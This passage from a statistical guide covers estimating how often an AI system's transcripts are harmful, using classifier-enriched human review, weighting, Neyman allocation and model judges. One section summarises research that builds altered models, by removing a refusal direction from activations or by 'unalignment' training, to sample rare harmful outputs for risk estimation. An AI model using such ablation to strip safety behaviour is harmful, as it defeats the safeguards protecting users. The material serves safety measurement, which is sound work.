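$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1{,}000}{10{,}000} + 990{,}000 \times \frac{1{,}000}{990{,}000} = 2{,}000 .$$

The developer should also compare the number of transcripts in the frame with a separate count of the week's traffic, since a transcript missing from the frame has no saved probability to inspect. If two teams sample the same traffic and pool their samples, either team can select a given transcript. A flagged transcript with a 10% chance of selection in one draw and an independent 1% chance in the other has a combined chance of $1 - 0.9 \times 0.99$, or 10.9%.

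**Among transcripts with the same flag, selection must not depend on harm.** A random draw within each stratum guarantees this, because the draw uses no information about a transcript except its flag. Without a random draw, very little can be concluded from the labels. Choi and colleagues calculate what can be concluded from audited labels when nothing is known about the unaudited cases. In the running example, reviewers have found 201 harmful transcripts and have not read 998,000 others, so the true harm rate could be anything from 0.02% to 99.8%. The weighted estimate is credible only because the unread transcripts in each stratum resemble the ones reviewers read.

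Medical researchers face the same issue when they evaluate screening tests, because they rarely give everyone the definitive test. A standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that whether someone gets the definitive test depends only on the screening results and not directly on whether the person is ill. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a prostate cancer study with three screening tests. Of the 221 participants who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, and that was because a computer system had detected a suspicious lesion. The Begg–Greenes formula uses that one result to represent the other 220, even though the person was not chosen at random and the reason for the biopsy is obviously related to cancer. Day and colleagues repeat the usual recommendation to verify a random sample of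 the people who screen negative.

A developer can't test this condition directly, since nobody knows which unread transcripts are harmful. But the logs record other facts about every transcript, such as its length, language and topic, and the reviewed transcripts should match their stratum on all of them. If 12% of unflagged transcripts have more than 50 messages, then about 120 of the 1,000 reviewed ones should too, give or take 20. If only 60 do, something has removed long transcripts after the draw. The developer can also save the random seed, rerun the draw and confirm that it selects the transcripts that reviewers labeled.

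**The flags and the population counts must come from the same frame and the same threshold.** The weights in the example rely on 10,000 flagged transcripts in the week. Suppose an engineer reruns an updated classifier over the logs and it flags 20,000. If the developer applies the new count to the old sample, the estimate becomes

$$0.02 \times 20\% + 0.98 \times 0.1\% = 0.498\% ,$$

about two thirds too high. The 20% came from transcripts that the old classifier flagged, and the extra 10,000 are probably less harmful. The remedy is to store each flag with its transcript, along with the classifier version and threshold, and to calculate the counts from the same saved file that supplied the sample.

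**The harm label must mean the same thing in every stratum.** For contestable judgments such as harm, Chew and Williams define the true label as the one that a stated review process would assign. The developer therefore has to use the same process for flagged and unflagged transcripts. The process can easily differ between them. Specialists might read the flagged transcripts while contractors read the rest, or reviewers might see the flag and look harder for evidence to confirm it. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that when patients get different definitive tests, the resulting bias can go in either direction.

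Labeling too many transcripts as harmful distorts the estimate most in the unflagged stratum, because each reviewed transcript there represents 990. If contractors label as harmful two borderline unflagged transcripts that specialists would have rejected, the stratum has three harmful transcripts instead of one and the estimate rises from 0.299% to 0.497%. To prevent this, the developer can shuffle both strata into one queue and hide the flag from reviewers. If different teams have already labeled the strata, the developer can give both teams the same few hundred transcripts to see whether they apply the same standard.

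The meaning of the label can also change over time. YouTube reported in June 2025 that stricter rules on online gambling had slightly raised its Violative View Rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. An estimate that mixed labels from before and after such a change would not measure the violation rate under either set of rules.

### Does the classifier have to be "independent"?

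Discussions of this method often include a demand that the classifier be independent, which could mean several things.

It could mean that the flag is independent of harm, which the estimate does not require and a developer should not want. The classifier would then be the random one in the table above, and enrichment would be useless because 1,000 flagged transcripts would contain only about three harmful ones, the same as any other 1,000.

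What the estimate does need is for *selection* to be independent of harm once the flag is known. In symbols, with $F$ for the flag,

$$P(I = 1 \mid F, y) = P(I = 1 \mid F).$$

The qualification about the flag is essential. In the running example, if the estimate is correct, about 6.7% of all harmful transcripts went to review, compared with 0.18% of harmless ones. Selection therefore depended heavily on harm, but only through the flag, which the developer recorded and can correct for. Among flagged transcripts, harmful and harmless ones had the same 10% chance of being reviewed.

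Someone worried about labeling mistakes may mean that reviewers' errors should be independent of the flag. This matters when the developer corrects for those errors, because a single recall and false positive rate will not describe reviewers who err more often on flagged transcripts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that the reliability of model judges is rarely uniform, and estimates separate error rates for different groups of outputs.

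Finally, the demand may be for independence between two classifiers. Some methods use how often two classifiers agree to estimate how much harm both have missed, and these methods assume that the classifiers make independent mistakes on harmful transcripts. A developer needs such methods only when nobody has reviewed the unflagged transcripts. The assumption is also doubtful for language models. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) had three language models decide which grants on US tax filings were for research, and compared their answers with labels that human readers had agreed on. All three models differed from the human label on 3.8% of the sampled texts, whereas independent errors would have produced 0.2%. Koomullil notes that this pooled comparison does not directly test independence given the true label.

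### Common ways the conditions fail

Reviewers may skip long transcripts because they take too much time. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 flagged transcripts in the sample were very long, and 60 of those were harmful. If reviewers skip all 100, long transcripts have no chance of being labeled, even though the design gave them the same chance as other flagged transcripts. Reviewers then find 140 harmful transcripts among the remaining 900, or 15.6%, and the estimated harm rate falls from 0.299% to about 0.255%.

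If reviewers read some of the long transcripts, and their choice of which to read was unrelated to harm, the developer can put long flagged transcripts in a separate stratum and weight the labeled ones to represent the whole stratum. If reviewers read none, weighting can't correct the estimate, so the developer has to get the reviews finished or exclude long transcripts from the frame and report a rate for shorter ones only.

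A label can also be missing because the item is harmful. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which explains how YouTube measures violations, Liu (2019) gives the example of harmful videos that take longer to verify. A rate calculated before those reviews are complete is too low, and Liu says the estimators cannot correct this. Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing. According to Barnett, YouTube waits 14 days after the end of a quarter before including the human verdicts in the calculation.

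A backlog that depends only on the flag is easier to deal with, but it still requires new weights. Suppose reviewers finish all 1,000 flagged transcripts and a random 500 of the 1,000 unflagged ones. They find 200 harmful transcripts in the first group and an average of 0.5 in the second. With the original weights of 0.02 and 1.98, the weighted number of finds averages 4.99. Dividing by the planned 2,000 reviews gives 0.25%, which is too low, and dividing by the 1,500 completed reviews gives 0.33%, which is too high. The stratified average avoids both errors and again averages 0.299% if the developer divides the finds in each stratum by the number of reviews completed there, 1,000 and 500. Liu recommends the same approach, known as *post-stratification*, when the chance of a missing verdict depends on the classifier's score but, among transcripts with the same score, not on the label.

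If the classifier's threshold changes in the middle of the week, the correction still works if the developer draws the sample at the end of the week from the flags as recorded, because each transcript still has one flag and one known chance of review. The correction can go wrong when sampling runs continuously. Suppose the classifier flags 5,000 transcripts in the first half of the week and, after the threshold drops, 15,000 in the second half. Reviewers read 500 flagged transcripts from each half and find 100 harmful in the first and 40 in the second.

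| Half of the week | Flagged | Reviewed | Found harmful | Estimated harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the change | 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 1,000 |
| After the change | 15,000 | 500 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Halves kept separate | 20,000 | 1,000 | 140 | 2,200 |
| Halves pooled | 20,000 | 1,000 | 140 | 2,800 |

Flagged transcripts had a 1 in 10 chance of review before the change and a 1 in 30 chance after it, but pooling treats them all as if the chance were 1 in 20. Treating the two halves as separate strata, for both flagged and unflagged transcripts, solves this problem.

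When Dobi and colleagues update their risk model, they run the measurement with both the old and new scores and check that the two estimates agree within their statistical uncertainty. The new scores should mainly change the width of the interval. A clear jump in the estimate suggests a mistake in the weights or the counts.

Removing duplicates changes what the developer is counting. Koomullil's data show how extreme this can be: a single text, the word "Education", appeared on 45,082 grant records worth $13.9 billion. A reader labels that text once, but the label applies to all of those records. Similarly, if a developer merges identical transcripts before sampling, an automated script that produced the same harmful exchange 5,000 times becomes one entry in the frame. The estimate is then a rate among *distinct* transcripts. To recover the rate in all traffic, the developer has to record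 the number of copies $c_j$ of each distinct transcript $j$ and use it in the estimate:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in S} \frac{c_j\, y_j}{\pi_j},$$

where $S$ is the sample of distinct transcripts and $N$ is the number of transcripts before merging.

This only works for exact copies. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a transcript may be harmful even if another that begins identically is not. Deleting duplicates after the draw is worse, because a transcript's chance of remaining in the sample then depends on how many copies of it the sampler happened to pick. If the aim is just to save time, reviewers can read one copy and apply its label to every identical copy in the sample.

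If a classifier blocks outputs before users see them, the developer has to decide whether the harm rate should measure what the model produces or what users receive. Suppose the developer's system blocks all 10,000 flagged outputs in the example. The model still produced an estimated 2,990 harmful outputs in a million, or 0.299%. Users received 990,000 outputs, of which about 990 were harmful, or 0.1%. The frame should include the blocked outputs when estimating the model's rate and exclude them when estimating the users' rate. Pinterest estimates the rate for users, since its frame covers only content that somebody viewed that day.

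A developer who wants the rate at which the model produces harmful outputs must also have kept the blocked text. If the system deletes it, those outputs have no chance of review. If the log stores only the refusal message that the user saw, reviewers will mark the transcript harmless and the estimate will fall toward 0.1%, even though the sampling frame looks complete. Blocking also complicates comparisons over time, because lowering the blocking threshold can reduce the rate among delivered outputs even when the model's behavior hasn't changed.

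### Adding transcripts that users reported

Besides the transcripts that the classifier flagged, developers often have transcripts that users reported. They may be tempted to add these to the sample, since reviewers have already read them and many are harmful. Suppose users reported 100 transcripts that the classifier had not flagged, and reviewers found 80 of them harmful.

If the developer simply adds these to the unflagged sample, it contains 1,100 transcripts, of which 81 are harmful. That is 7.36%, and applied to the 990,000 unflagged transcripts it implies 72,900 harmful ones. With the 2,000 from the flagged stratum, the estimated harm rate is

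$$\frac{2{,}000 + 72{,}900}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 7.5\% ,$$

up from 0.299%. The labels are all correct, and the classifier is the same. But users reported those transcripts because something was wrong with them, so among unflagged transcripts selection now depends on harm. The calculation treats each reported transcript as a representative of 900 others, when it represents only itself.

The developer can fix this by making the reports a separate stratum. Reviewers read all 100, so each had an inclusion probability of 1 and counts once. Surveys usually treat such units this way. *Exact balanced random imputation for sample survey data* (2016) explains that units certain to be in the sample get a probability of 1, and the statistician recalculates the probabilities of the remaining units without them. If none of the 1,000 randomly drawn unflagged transcripts was among the reported ones, the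 result is as follows.

| Stratum | Transcripts in the week | Reviewed | Found harmful | Each counts for | Estimated harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged, not reported | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Unflagged, not reported | 989,900 | 1,000 | 1 | 989.9 | 990 |
| Reported | 100 | 100 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,100 | 281 | | 3,070 |

The estimate is now 0.307%. The difference from 0.299% is much smaller than the effect of finding one more or one fewer harmful transcript in the random unflagged sample, so it does not suggest that the original estimate was wrong. The developer could also have left the reports out, because reported transcripts were already in the frame and each had the same 1 in 990 chance of review as any other unflagged transcript.

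The repair works only if the new stratum includes every transcript reported that week. Suppose users reported 500 transcripts, and reviewers read only the 100 that looked worst and found 80 harmful. That result is little help in estimating how many of the other 400 are harmful. If reviewers instead read a random 100 of the 500, each transcript they read counts for five. The developer also needs a fixed deadline for reports and has to keep each transcript in only one stratum. A transcript that is both flagged and reported moves from the flagged stratum to the reported one, even if the random draw had already selected it. Transcripts that employees or journalists bring to the developer's attention can be handled the same way.

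User reports cannot replace the random sample of unflagged transcripts. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the measured prevalence of violations, and they note that some users do not report content they were looking for. Similarly, a person who asked an AI system for help with a crime and received it has little reason to report the response.

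## Choosing how many flagged and unflagged transcripts to review

The weighted estimate is right on average for any split of the reviews that includes both flagged and unflagged transcripts. But the split affects how far a single week's estimate is likely to be from the true rate. In the running example, the developer split 2,000 reviews evenly, which gives the flagged transcripts more reviews than a precise estimate requires.

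### The most precise split

Let $Q_s$ be the share of the traffic in stratum $s$, $p_s$ the share of its transcripts that are harmful, and $n_s$ the number that reviewers read. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no label is $S_s = \sqrt{p_s(1-p_s)}$, which is largest when half the transcripts are harmful and near zero when almost none are. If reviewers read only a small part of each stratum, the variance of the weighted estimate is

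$$V = \sum_s \frac{Q_s^2 S_s^2}{n_s}.$$

Its square root is the *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

One more review in stratum $s$ lowers $V$ by about $Q_s^2S_s^2/n_s^2$. If that gain is larger in one stratum than in the other, the developer can improve the estimate by moving a review there. At the best split the gains are equal, so $n_s$ is proportional to $Q_sS_s$:

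$$n_s = n\,\frac{Q_s S_s}{\sum_t Q_t S_t}.$$

This is *Neyman allocation*, named after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. In the running example, $Q_sS_s$ is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.0040 for flagged transcripts and 0.99 × 0.0316 = 0.0313 for unflagged ones, so flagged transcripts should get about 11% of the 2,000 reviews.

| Split | Flagged reviewed | Unflagged reviewed | Harmful finds expected | Standard error (percentage points) |
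|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | about 1,980 | 6 | 0.122 |
| Equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 201 | 0.100 |
| Neyman allocation | 227 | 1,773 | 47 | 0.079 |
| 90% flagged | 1,800 | 200 | 360 | 0.221 |

Neyman allocation still enriches the sample, but less than an equal split does. A flagged transcript is about 13 times as likely to be reviewed as an unflagged one, compared with 99 times under the equal split. A simple random sample would need about 4,800 reviews to be as precise as Neyman allocation.

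A developer who also wants to study what the harm looks like may prefer the equal split to the most precise one. The equal split finds four times as many harmful transcripts but raises the standard error from 0.079 to 0.100.

The best split also changes if flagged transcripts take longer to review. *Sampling Rare Populations* (Kalton and Anderson, 1986) gives the rule for this case, which is to divide each stratum's $Q_sS_s$ by the square root of the time per review. If a flagged transcript takes four times as long as an unflagged one, the best use of the same working hours is to review about 102 flagged transcripts and 1,593 unflagged ones.

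### Why heavy enrichment can do worse than none

With 90% of the reviews on flagged transcripts, the estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of only 600. The 1,800 flagged reviews measure the rate of harm in the flagged stratum very well, but most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged stratum, where each of the 200 reviewed transcripts represents 4,950 in the traffic. About 82% of samples drawn this way contain no harmful unflagged transcript and give an estimate near 0.2%. Most of the others contain exactly one and give an estimate of about 0.7%. The estimate is therefore almost never close to the example's true rate of 0.299%.

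In this example, enrichment becomes worse than a simple random sample once flagged transcripts take up more than about two thirds of the reviews. The threshold depends on how much harm the classifier misses. Kalton and Anderson compare Neyman allocation with sampling every stratum at the same rate, for a trait that 5% of a population has. When half the people in the enriched stratum have the trait, Neyman allocation reduces the variance by only 15% if that stratum contains half of all cases, but by 90% if it contains every case. They warn that when the other stratum is large, it can contain a sizeable share of all cases even if only a small proportion of it has the trait. In the running example, only one unflagged transcript in a thousand is harmful, but those transcripts make up a third of all harm.

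A classifier's recall therefore limits how small any split can make the standard error. If the numbers of flagged and harmful transcripts stay at 10,000 and 2,990, the best split of 2,000 reviews gives a standard error of 0.108 percentage points when the classifier catches 30% of the harmful transcripts, 0.079 when it catches 67%, as in the example, and 0.037 when it catches 95%.

### The split depends on rates that nobody knows yet

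To calculate the best split, the developer needs $p_s$ for both strata, which the reviews are meant to estimate. A rough guess is good enough. If the developer's guess for the harm rate among unflagged transcripts is four times the true rate or a quarter of it, the standard error rises only from 0.079 to 0.081.

A guess of zero is much worse, and a small pilot can easily produce one. A pilot of 200 unflagged transcripts has an 82% chance of containing no harmful ones. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and a developer who puts it into Neyman's formula will review no unflagged transcripts. The estimate would then miss a third of the harm, however many flagged transcripts the reviewers read. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) proves a similar result for experiments that use the same formula to set the sizes of the treatment and control groups. With any finite pilot, the loss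 of precision from using the pilot's estimates directly has no upper limit.

Less extreme errors can also make a pilot counterproductive. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, find that splits based on small pilots can be less precise than an even split when the two groups are about equally variable. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, this happens whenever one group's standard deviation is between 0.70 and 1.43 times the other's. The strata in the running example differ much more, by a factor of eight in $Q_sS_s$, so an even split is a poor fallback. But Cai and Rafi also find that heavy-tailed outcomes require larger pilots, and a label that is "yes" once in a thousand transcripts is an extreme case.

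One remedy is to set a minimum share of reviews for each stratum. Yamin considers this a blunt safeguard, because the developer fixes the minimum before knowing how informative the pilot will be. Yamin's own rule calculates a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and uses the midpoint in Neyman's formula. The rule can be applied to strata by multiplying each midpoint by $Q_s$. Suppose a pilot finds 40 harmful transcripts among 200 flagged ones and none among 200 unflagged ones. The harm rate among unflagged transcripts could be as high as about 1.5%, so their standard deviation is between 0 and 0.12, with a midpoint of 0.06. The rule then assigns about 125 of 2,000 reviews to flagged transcripts. The resulting standard error is 0.081, almost as low as possible.

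A developer who measures the harm rate every week can use reviews from earlier weeks instead of running a separate pilot. Ten weeks with 1,000 unflagged reviews each would yield about ten harmful transcripts, enough to roughly estimate the harm rate among unflagged transcripts.

### From two strata to a score

Most classifiers produce a score, which the developer turns into a flag by choosing a threshold. Dividing the traffic into several score bands keeps more of the information in the score. Suppose 90,000 of the 990,000 unflagged transcripts have borderline scores and contain 810 of the 990 harmful transcripts that the classifier missed. Those borderline transcripts can form a third stratum, and Neyman allocation applies to three strata as it does to two.

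| Score band | Transcripts | Harmful | Reviews | Chance of review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 2,000 | 317 | 3.2% |
| Borderline | 90,000 | 810 | 674 | 0.75% |
| Low | 900,000 | 180 | 1,009 | 0.11% |

The standard error falls from 0.079 to 0.056 with the same number of reviews. Half of the reviews still go to the low band, even though it contains only 6% of the harm.

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested score bands on a related problem, estimating an image classifier's accuracy from a few human labels. They sorted images into ten strata by how likely the classifier was to be right. On some tasks this made the estimate about ten times as efficient as a simple random sample, and on others it made no difference. When they calculated Neyman allocation from the scores, without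 a pilot, the estimate was sometimes worse than one from a simple random sample. On one dataset, the scores near 1 were too high, so the stratum containing them received too few labels. The problem went away when they used scores from a stronger model and *calibrated* them (adjusted them to match observed frequencies).

With very narrow score bands, each transcript effectively has its own sampling rate. If the score is a calibrated probability of harm $p$, Neyman's rule makes the chance of review proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or roughly $\sqrt{p}$ when harm is rare. A transcript that is 1,000 times as likely to be harmful as another should then be only about 30 times as likely to be reviewed. Sampling in proportion to $p$ would put too many high-scoring transcripts in the sample.

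### Pinterest's daily sample

Dobi and colleagues describe a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for more than a year. Item $j$ has $C_j$ views and a risk score $s_j$, and its sampling weight is

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon).$$

On each draw, an item's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The exponent $\nu$ sets how much views matter and $\gamma$ sets how much the risk score matters. With both at zero, every item is equally likely to be selected. Pinterest uses $\nu = \gamma = 1$, so an item's chance is roughly proportional to its views times its score.

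The constant $\epsilon$ is a floor that gives even an item with a score of zero some chance of selection. For AI transcripts counted once each, the sampling weight is $s_j^\gamma + \epsilon$. With $\gamma = 1$ and no floor, a harmful transcript with a score of 0.0001 would count as much in the estimate as 9,000 harmful ones with a score of 0.9. A floor of 0.01 reduces that to about 90. Dobi and colleagues recommend a floor below the lowest score observed, and use one in a million in their simulations. A floor that small keeps every item selectable but does little to limit extreme weights in the estimate.

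The estimate reverses the sampling weights. In Pinterest's configuration the views cancel, and for $m$ draws with replacement the estimated share of views that went to violating content is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} Y_i/(s_i+\epsilon)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} 1/(s_i+\epsilon)},$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if the item in draw $i$ breaks the rules.

The population can include tens of millions of items, so Pinterest selects the sample in a single pass. The program gives each item a random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1, computes $-\log(U_j)/w_j$, and keeps the $m$ items with the smallest results. Items with large weights tend to get small results, and the program needs to store only $m$ items at a time.

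Over a year of production, adding the score multiplied the proportion of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential. The company labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day per policy area. Dobi and colleagues calculate that this is enough to detect week-to-week changes in prevalence of about 5% to 6.5%.

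A sample with more violations can give a less precise estimate, as Pinterest's simulation shows. The simulation used 300,000 artificial items, of which 0.5% broke the rules, and repeated a sample of 10,000 draws 500 times for each value of $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by about 46%. Matching that precision without the score would have required more than three times as many labels. Raising $\gamma$ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At $\gamma = 4$, 20% of the sample broke the rules, but a few items with extreme weights dominated each estimate. The interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma = 1$, and wider than if Pinterest had ignored the score.

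To catch this problem, Pinterest monitors the *effective sample size*,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2},$$

where $a_i$ is the weight of draw $i$ in the estimate. It equals the number of draws when all weights are equal and shrinks as a few weights come to dominate. In the simulation it was 43% of the number of draws at $\gamma = 1$, 8% at $\gamma = 2$ and about 1% at $\gamma = 4$.

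The measure is useful as a warning, but it does not show how precisely a sample estimates the rate of a rare harm. In the running example, the equal split is as precise as about 3,000 random transcripts, yet the measure comes to about 1,020, which suggests that the sample is only half as informative as 2,000 random transcripts. The measure is too low because its formula does not account for most of the harm being in the transcripts with small weights.

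Dobi and colleagues simulated a degraded risk score by keeping the labels fixed and making the scores of violating and harmless items more alike, as may happen when content changes and the classifier does not. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate in every condition. The interval widened by 27% under moderate drift and 63% under severe drift, as the violating share of the sample fell from 1.9% to 1.2% and then 0.8%. Even after severe drift, the interval was slightly narrower than without the score. The effective sample size hardly changed despite the wider interval, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violations found.

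For a new policy, they recommend running $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$ side by side for a few days. The team then chooses the smallest $\gamma$ that finds enough violations, provided the effective sample size stays above a minimum set in advance. The simulation's exact values may not apply elsewhere because its scores and view counts are invented, but a developer can run the same comparison on its own traffic.

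### Labeling more transcripts with a model judge

Enrichment is useful because reviews are scarce, but a *model judge*, a language model that assigns the harm label, makes them less scarce. Pinterest's model judge labels more than a million items a day, about 100 times as many as human reviewers, and costs roughly 95% less per label. A developer could have such a judge label 100,000 randomly chosen transcripts. In the running example, that sample would contain about 299 harmful transcripts, and the standard error would be 0.017 percentage points, much smaller than any split of 2,000 human reviews between flagged and unflagged transcripts can achieve.

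That standard error leaves out the judge's mistakes, whose effect on the estimate does not shrink as the sample grows. If the judge wrongly labels one in a thousand harmless transcripts as harmful, the measured rate rises by about 0.1 percentage points, nearly six times the standard error.

A developer can combine the two by having the judge label everything and people review a random part of it. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human reviews this saves. Suppose that $n^*$ human reviews would give the desired precision without a judge. If the judge labels $N$ transcripts and $\rho$ is the correlation between its labels and the human ones, the number of human reviews needed is

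$$n = \frac{n^*(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^2\,n^*/N}.$$

With $n^* = 200$, $\rho^2 = 0.7$ and $N = 2{,}000$, 65 human reviews are enough. Adding more judge labels cannot reduce the number of human reviews needed below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 here. If a pilot overestimates $\rho^2$, the developer will plan too few human reviews.

For rare harms, $\rho^2$ can be low even when the judge seems accurate. In the running example, a judge that flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 1% of harmless ones has a $\rho^2$ of about 0.19, because most of the transcripts it flags are harmless. Using this judge would reduce the number of human reviews needed by at most 19%. With the judge and 2,000 human reviews of randomly chosen transcripts, the standard error would be about 0.110 percentage points.

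The same judge helps much more if the developer uses its verdict as the flag and applies Neyman allocation to the 2,000 human reviews, which gives a standard error of about 0.050. Kim also recommends doing more human reviews where the judge predicts human labels poorly. In an example with two groups of 500 items, the best allocation needs 94 human reviews, while another equally precise allocation needs 195.

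### Drawing outputs from an altered model

Enriched review can only find harm that has already occurred in the traffic. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular query, even if it does so only once in 10,000 attempts. They use *importance sampling*, which means they draw answers from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then weight those answers to represent the original model.

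Let $p(x \mid c)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $x$ to query $c$, and $q(x \mid c)$ the probability for the altered model. With $h(x)$ equal to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

$$\hat{P}(\text{harm} \mid c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i).$$

The ratio $p/q$ works like one divided by the inclusion probability. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/1,000. The developer can calculate the ratio exactly because a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment it produces. As with transcripts, the estimate is unbiased only if the altered model could produce any harmful answer that the original could.

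Angell and colleagues build the altered model by partly removing a direction associated with refusing from the original model's internal activations as it writes. This direction is the average difference between the original's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Removing more of it yields more harmful answers but also makes the ratios more variable, much like raising $\gamma$ at Pinterest. They can keep the altered model close to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities at each step, or by switching back to the original after the first part of the answer. They choose the settings that work best on a tenth of the queries.

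Tests of the method used five open-weight models and 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for only 1.6% of the requests, but it gave a harmful answer to 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 random attempts. Estimates from the altered models generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary attempts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

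Ten thousand attempts cannot confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000, and the comparison left out queries for which none of those attempts produced harm. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, therefore tested importance sampling on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. They train the altered model by changing its weights and, unlike Angell and colleagues, do not need examples of the harm to start from. In the setting easiest to verify, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from an altered version of the small model GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16.

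Yang and colleagues also describe a failure that resembles over-enrichment. An altered model may produce one kind of harmful answer very often but rarely produce another kind that the original also gives. Most samples then miss the second kind, so the estimate is too low, while an occasional sample includes one with a huge weight. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They pause at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in harm, then allocate more of the remaining samples to rare groups that seem likely to do so. Each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor. They can also reuse the same answers if the definition of harm changes.

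These methods estimate a probability for each query, so they give a harm rate for real traffic only if the queries represent that traffic. In tests by Angell and colleagues, rewording a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in 7 million to one in 700. A developer could draw prompts at random from the logs and average their estimated probabilities, but Angell and colleagues leave such a test on realistic prompts to future work. The average would describe how often the model is expected to produce harm on that traffic, while the review sample estimates how much harm it actually produced that week.

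## Computing the harm rate and its interval

Once the reviews are finished, the developer can compute the harm rate with a few multiplications. The interval around it takes more care, because when harm is rare, a single transcript can account for a large part of the estimate.

### Three formulas for the rate

With the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a harmful transcript in the running example counts as 10 if the classifier flagged it and as 990 if not. If $S$ is the set of reviewed transcripts, the estimated number of harmful ones in the week is

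$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = 200 \times 10 + 1 \times 990 = 2{,}990 ,$$

and dividing by the million transcripts in the frame gives 0.299%.

The *Hájek estimator* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the known size of the frame:

$$\hat{R}_H = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i \in S} 1/\pi_i} .$$

The third formula is the stratified mean, $\sum_s Q_s \bar{y}_s$. All three formulas give 0.299% here because the weights of the reviewed transcripts add up to the size of each stratum (1,000 × 10 = 10,000 and 1,000 × 990 = 990,000). This happens whenever the developer fixes the number of reviews in each stratum and the reviewers finish them. The formulas give different results when the number of reviews is left to chance. Suppose the logging system selects transcripts at random as they arrive, keeping each flagged one with a probability of 10% and each unflagged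 one with a probability of 1 in 990. It keeps 1,050 flagged and 940 unflagged transcripts, and reviewers find that 210 of the flagged ones and 1 of the unflagged ones are harmful.

| Estimator | Calculation | Harm rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Horvitz–Thompson | 3,090 / 1,000,000 | 0.309% |
| Hájek | 3,090 / 941,100 | 0.328% |
| Stratified mean | 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.106% | 0.305% |

The stratified mean is the best choice here because it corrects for having slightly too many flagged transcripts and too few unflagged ones. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator doesn't adjust for this, and the Hájek estimator adjusts only for the total.

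The Hájek estimator is useful when the developer does not know the denominator. Suppose the developer wants the harm rate among medical conversations, but only the reviewers record the topic. The developer then cannot count the medical conversations from the logs and has to estimate their number from the reviewed sample. When Dobi and colleagues break down Pinterest's figures by country or type of page, they divide by the logged number of views if they have it, and otherwise estimate the denominator too.

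### Almost all the uncertainty is in the unflagged stratum

To estimate the variance, $\hat{V}$, the developer puts the shares that reviewers found into the formula used for planning the sample. Multiplying the standard errors by a million expresses them as numbers of transcripts, which are easier to read.

| Stratum | Estimated harmful | Variance | Share of variance | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
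| Flagged | 2,000 | 16,000 | 1.6% | 126 |
| Unflagged | 990 | 979,000 | 98.4% | 990 |
| Total | 2,990 | 995,000 | 100% | 998 |

Flagged transcripts account for two thirds of the estimated harm but less than 2% of the variance. Finding one more harmful transcript in the flagged sample would raise the estimated total by 10, while finding one more in the unflagged sample would raise it by 990.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here it runs from 1,035 to 4,945 transcripts, or from about 0.10% to 0.49%. The lower end is not believable, because flagged transcripts alone contribute about 0.20%. A total of 1,035 would mean that at most a tenth of the flagged transcripts were harmful, but reviewers found harm in a fifth of a random sample of 1,000 of them.

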